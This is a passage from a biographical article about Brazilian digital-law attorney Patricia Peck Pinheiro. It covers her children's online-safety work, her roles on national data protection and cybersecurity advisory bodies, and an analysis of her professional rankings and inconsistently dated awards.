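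Bahia's public prosecutor's office put a copy of the 2015 booklet on its website, so the material reached at least one public body outside São Paulo. It is unclear how many schools and families used it, or whether it changed how children behaved online. Testing the effect on behavior would require comparing children who had the lessons with similar children who hadn't, since most families learned more about the internet during those years anyway.

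It is equally uncertain whether the institute is active in 2026. Peck Pinheiro described the movement as still running in her May 2020 CV, and InterSaberes still called her president of the institute in November 2022, but her title doesn't show that the institute was still producing materials or visiting schools.

She has also written about children and schools. She wrote book chapters on the "digital family" in 2012, digital citizenship and ethics in 2013, and teachers and pupils on social networks in 2014. In 2018 she wrote about teachers and pupils again in a publication for Agrinho, an education programme of the rural training service Senar.

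### Leaving children alone online

In 2014, Peck Pinheiro wrote an article about *abandono digital* ("digital abandonment"), her phrase for leaving children unsupervised online. Parents may have no idea who their child is talking to on a phone, even when the child looks safe because they know the child is in the bedroom.

At a Senate hearing on 16 August 2023, she used a related comparison, calling the internet "the biggest street on the planet" in her slides, *Comemoração dos 5 anos da lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2023). The comparison suggests that parents should be as careful about a young child's phone use as they would be about leaving the child alone on a busy street. She also pointed the senators to a news report on growing social media use among children aged eight and under. The slide gives the number of people online as seven billion. The actual figure for 2023 was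 about 5.4 billion, though her argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

"Abandonment" is a strong word that suggests a failure of duty and perhaps legal liability, since Brazilian courts have ordered some parents to pay damages for *abandono afetivo*, or emotional abandonment. But supervision is a matter of degree. A parent who gives a six-year-old unlimited access to social media has neglected something important, while one who doesn't read a sixteen-year-old's private messages may be respecting the child's privacy. A useful legal test would have to consider the child's age, the risks of the service and what the parents could reasonably have known.

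The street comparison also leaves out the companies that run social networks. They decide which videos a child sees next and whether strangers can send messages, and parents can change only some of those settings. On another slide at the same hearing, Peck Pinheiro wrote of social networks that "we are responsible". If "we" includes companies and lawmakers as well as parents, her position is more balanced than the phrase *abandono digital* suggests.

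## What public roles has she held, and how has she been recognised?

Peck Pinheiro's main public appointment was to the CNPD (*Conselho Nacional de Proteção de Dados Pessoais e da Privacidade*), the national council on data protection policy, where she was a full member in 2022 and led the work on education. In 2024 she also joined the federal government's cybersecurity committee. Both bodies advise the government and cannot fine companies.

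### What the council does

The Presidência da República's *Decreto Nº 10.474, de 26 de agosto de 2020* (2020) sets out the council's duties. The council proposes guidelines for a national data protection policy and evaluates each year how well the government carries it out. It also suggests actions to the ANPD, produces studies, holds public hearings and teaches the public about data protection. Only the ANPD can impose the LGPD's penalties, including fines.

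The council has 23 full members, each with an alternate. Ten come from public bodies and the committee that coordinates Brazil's internet. The other 13 come from civil society, research institutions, employers' confederations, business associations and groups representing workers. These 13 serve two-year terms and may serve a second. Nobody is paid to serve on the council.

Avelino, Fonseca and Pompeu (2023) traced how the first 13 got their seats in *Participação social e proteção de dados*, a study for the government research institute Ipea. The ANPD invited nominations in February 2021 and received 122. It published the candidates' CVs, and at least one nomination was withdrawn after public criticism over a conflict of interest. The ANPD's directors then listed three names for each seat, from which Brazil's president chose a full member and an alternate. Twelve of the 13 full members had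 law degrees. Since 31 January 2024, the Justice Ministry has drawn up the lists after consulting the ANPD's directors.

### A workers' seat with business backing

Peck Pinheiro held one of the two seats for workers' representatives. Nine organisations had nominated her, in three different categories:

- **Research institutions:** the Instituto iStart, which she founded herself.
- **Business:** associations of machinery makers (Abimaq), private colleges (ABMES), drinks companies (Abrabe), pharmacy chains (Abrafarma) and retailers (IDV), along with the Digital Law Academy.
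- **Workers:** Anapri, an association of international relations professionals, and OAB-SP, the São Paulo bar association.

The official paperwork is unclear about which of her nominators put her in the seat. *Voto Nº 3/2021/ANPD/JR/DIR/ANPD/PROTOCOLO/PR* (Rael, 2021), the vote by which an ANPD director proposed the lists, places her in the workers' category but credits the six business nominators instead of Anapri and OAB-SP, which had nominated her in that category. Perhaps the ANPD treated all her nominations as one application and copied the wrong names when it chose a category. Anapri and OAB-SP therefore most likely nominated her for the seat she took.

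Her category improved her chances, because the two workers' seats attracted only nine nominations, compared with 47 for the two business seats. Her rivals on the list of three were Cláudio Rocha, from a union of staff at regulatory agencies, and Sergio Luiz Leite of Força Sindical, a national union federation. The president made Peck Pinheiro the full member and Rocha her alternate.

Avelino and colleagues think workers may have had too little representation on the council. Any "representative entity", union or not, could nominate someone for the workers' two seats, while business associations and employers' confederations had five seats in total. Peck Pinheiro's appointment to one of the workers' seats supports their point, because her law firm advises companies. She would represent workers if the council discussed, for example, employers who monitor staff email.

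The machinery makers who nominated Peck Pinheiro could not tell her how to vote, because each seat belongs to the person and not to the nominating organisations. Their nomination therefore doesn't mean she took the employers' side. She was also well qualified in data protection, as the rules required. But she was hardly a workers' representative in the ordinary sense, whereas Débora Sirotheau, who took the other workers' seat, had been nominated by two union bodies.

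### When did she serve?

The CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2022* (2022) lists Peck Pinheiro among the full members. It dates the first appointments to presidential decrees of 9 August 2021, but also cites others from September 2021 to June 2022. If she was in the first group, her two-year term ran until August 2023. It is unclear whether she served a second.

The council was active for much less than two years. Bruno Bioni, a member from Data Privacy Brasil, described its problems in *Nota Pública do conselheiro Bruno Brioni sobre o CNPD 2021-2023* (Bioni, 2023) when he sought a second term. He wrote that the members spent months arguing about their rules of procedure, agreed on them only in March 2022, and last met in December 2022. The federal government then changed, and by June 2023 it still hadn't appointed a new chair, the only person who could call a meeting. Bioni put the council's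 effective working time at about nine months.

### The education group

In April 2022 the council set up five working groups of seven members each. Bioni names Peck Pinheiro as coordinator of the education group. His account is good independent evidence of her role, because he had failed to become a coordinator himself and joined her group as an ordinary member. The group had 60 days to finish its work, the shortest deadline of the five, though the council later extended the groups' terms.

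The CNPD credits the education group with 13 pieces of work but describes only some of them. The group collected teaching material from data protection authorities in countries with laws comparable to the LGPD and surveyed what Brazilian public bodies and companies used internally. It also organised a data protection event on 15 September 2022, with speakers from Brazil and abroad.

Another of its proposals, a national data protection day, was included in a Senate bill. Bioni and two other members later asked the Senate to hold it on the birthday of Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar who had died while serving on the council. By June 2023 the bill was pending in the Chamber of Deputies.

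Bioni contributed a technical note on how to pay for teaching people to protect their personal data. It recommended using Brazil's fund for collective rights, which receives the fines the ANPD collects under the LGPD from companies that mishandle personal data.

The group's hardest question concerned children. The LGPD allows an organisation to use personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent, a legal obligation or the organisation's "legitimate interest", but its article on children emphasises parental consent. The ANPD asked the council whether organisations could also rely on the other grounds for children's data, and Peck Pinheiro's group prepared the council's reply.

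If consent were the only legal ground for processing children's data, a school might need a parent's permission for records that the law already requires it to keep. But allowing every ground could let a games company claim a legitimate interest in tracking what a ten-year-old plays. Bioni and several colleagues thought it was too early for the council to take a position, and at their request the council heard two outside experts with different views. Most members then decided that all the legal grounds could apply, and Bioni dissented. The ANPD adopted a similar position in May 2023, provided that the child's best interests come first.

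This was probably the group's most consequential work, because it contributed directly to a decision by the ANPD. Peck Pinheiro's own vote is unknown, and her writing on "digital abandonment" doesn't settle which legal grounds she would allow companies to use.

The value of the rest is harder to judge, because the count of 13 includes both small and large tasks and doesn't show who used the results. Another group on the council gathered 161 suggestions for the national data protection policy, but Bioni wrote in 2023 that the council had not made significant progress on the policy or the annual evaluations, its two main legal duties.

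### Cybersecurity and professional associations

Peck Pinheiro's next federal appointment was to the National Cybersecurity Committee (CNCiber), which the government created in December 2023. Its April 2025 minutes on gov.br describe it as an advisory body that proposes solutions to the executive branch. The Institutional Security Office's *Ordinance No. 6, of February 9, 2024* (2024) appointed the first members. Peck Pinheiro received one of the three civil-society seats, with Lucas Grandini Arthuso as her alternate.

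The committee first met on 20 March 2024, at the presidential palace in Brasília. According to CNCiber's *Ata da 1ª Reunião Ordinária* (2024), the holder of her seat joined a 13-member group that would propose a new body to govern cybersecurity in Brazil. The subject suited her, since she had complained to senators about federal cybersecurity policy in 2021. But the minutes list the group's members by seat, not name, so it isn't certain she did the work herself.

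She may no longer be on the committee. On 23 December 2024, CNCiber approved lists of three candidates for vacancies in the categories that include civil society (CNCiber, 2024). It is unclear whether she was a candidate or kept her seat.

The Lattes CV in the Tribunal Regional Eleitoral do Ceará's *Solicitação de capacitação para servidores* (2020) lists three association posts, all still current in May 2020:

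- legal vice-president of ASEGI, an association of information security professionals and companies, from 2014
- arbitrator at CAESP, a private arbitration council in São Paulo, from 2015
- ethics adviser to ABED, the Brazilian distance-education association, from 2017

The arbitration post matches her doctoral thesis, in which she recommended arbitration for international disputes about data. Her CV doesn't give the number of cases she has decided.

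### Rankings by clients and colleagues

Legal directories provide the best outside evidence of her professional standing. In early 2026, Chambers ranked her in Band 4 for data protection and Band 5 for technology in Brazil. Each band groups lawyers it considers of similar standing in one field and country, with Band 1 the highest. Its researchers read material that law firms submit and interview clients and other lawyers. Most lawyers aren't ranked in any band, so Band 4 is still selective, but several groups of Brazilian data protection lawyers rank above hers.

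Her position in the Chambers rankings is modest for someone who has practised digital law since 2004 and wrote a well-known textbook on it. Chambers mainly considers current legal work and what clients think of it, so her books and public teaching may count for little. Her individual rankings were also recent, as she had been listed for three years in data protection and one in technology.

Best Lawyers has recognised Peck Pinheiro since 2021, according to its profile *Patricia Peck Garrido Pinheiro*, and currently lists her for intellectual property and for privacy and data security. The directory surveys lawyers about their colleagues and doesn't divide listed lawyers into bands. Its method probably favours Peck Pinheiro, because many lawyers know her from her books and talks.

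Legal 500 ranks firms in tiers based on their submissions, interviews and client comments. Its entry on Peck Advogados assesses the whole practice and is not a personal award.

Her longest-running recognition comes from the "most admired" lists of the Brazilian publisher Análise Editorial, which asks the heads of legal departments at large companies which lawyers they admire. All of her listings are for intellectual property. They show that potential clients knew her name, though they may not have hired her.

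### Prizes with more than one date

The summary at the top of Peck Pinheiro's CV doesn't match the list of awards further down. Serpro's short biography gives a third version of the Análise dates.

| Award | CV summary | CV itemised list | Serpro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Análise "most admired" | 2007 to 2018 | 2008 to 2019 | 2007 to 2019 |
| Security Leaders | 2012, 2015 | 2012, 2014 | 2012, 2015 |
| LEC, digital compliance | 2018 | 2017 | 2018 |
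| FIT Impacta, best lecturer | 2009, 2010 | 2006, 2007, 2010 | Not mentioned |
| Order of Military Judicial Merit | 2017 | 2018 | No date |

According to the summary, she won 11 consecutive Análise awards from 2007 to 2018, but that span is 12 years if both ends count. The itemised list also has 12 awards, dated from 2008 to 2019. She may have dated the same awards by survey year in one place and by cover year in the other. Serpro's figure of 13 years could then come from combining the 2007 start with the 2019 end. All three versions include the 11 years from 2008 to 2018, so that is the safest claim, although it still relies on her own account.

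The summary gives earlier years than the itemised list for the Análise awards and the military justice medal, but later years for Security Leaders and LEC, so a delay between winning an award and receiving it can't explain every difference in the table. Some of the dates are probably mistakes. Serpro's text agrees with the summary on two prizes, but this is weak evidence because the text probably comes from her too. Only the organisers' records could confirm the correct dates.

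Most of these prizes come from inside the industry. Conteúdo Editorial, which gives the Security Leaders award, is a publisher, and LEC specialises in compliance. The company TI Brasil Intelligence named her among the "cream" of information security professionals in 2006 and 2008, and the summary and the list agree on this award. FIT Impacta, a technology college in São Paulo, honoured her teaching on information security. The Tribunal Regional Eleitoral do Ceará copy of her CV gives no selection criteria for any of these prizes, so it is hard to know how much competition she faced.

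The three earliest prizes she lists are for literature: a poetry award from the Instituto Piaget in Lisbon in 1992, before she started her law degree; a 1993 prize for the best *crônica* (a short literary essay) from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro; and a 1998 literary prize from USP.

### Five medals

The CV also lists five medals:

- the Army's Medalha do Pacificador (2009)
- the Navy's Mérito Tamandaré medal (2011)
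- the Army's Order of Military Merit (2012)
- the Superior Military Court's Order of Military Judicial Merit (2017 or 2018)
- the Order of Merit of the military prosecution service (2019)

Peck Pinheiro calls all five "military medals", but the last two come from a court and a prosecution service that deal with military crimes, not from the armed forces. The awarding bodies also honour civilians who have helped them, so receiving the medals doesn't mean she served in the military. The Superior Military Court may have chosen her in 2017 and presented the medal in 2018, so either date would be defensible.

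She doesn't say what the medals were for, but her cybersecurity classes at the Army's intelligence school are a likely reason for the two from the Army.
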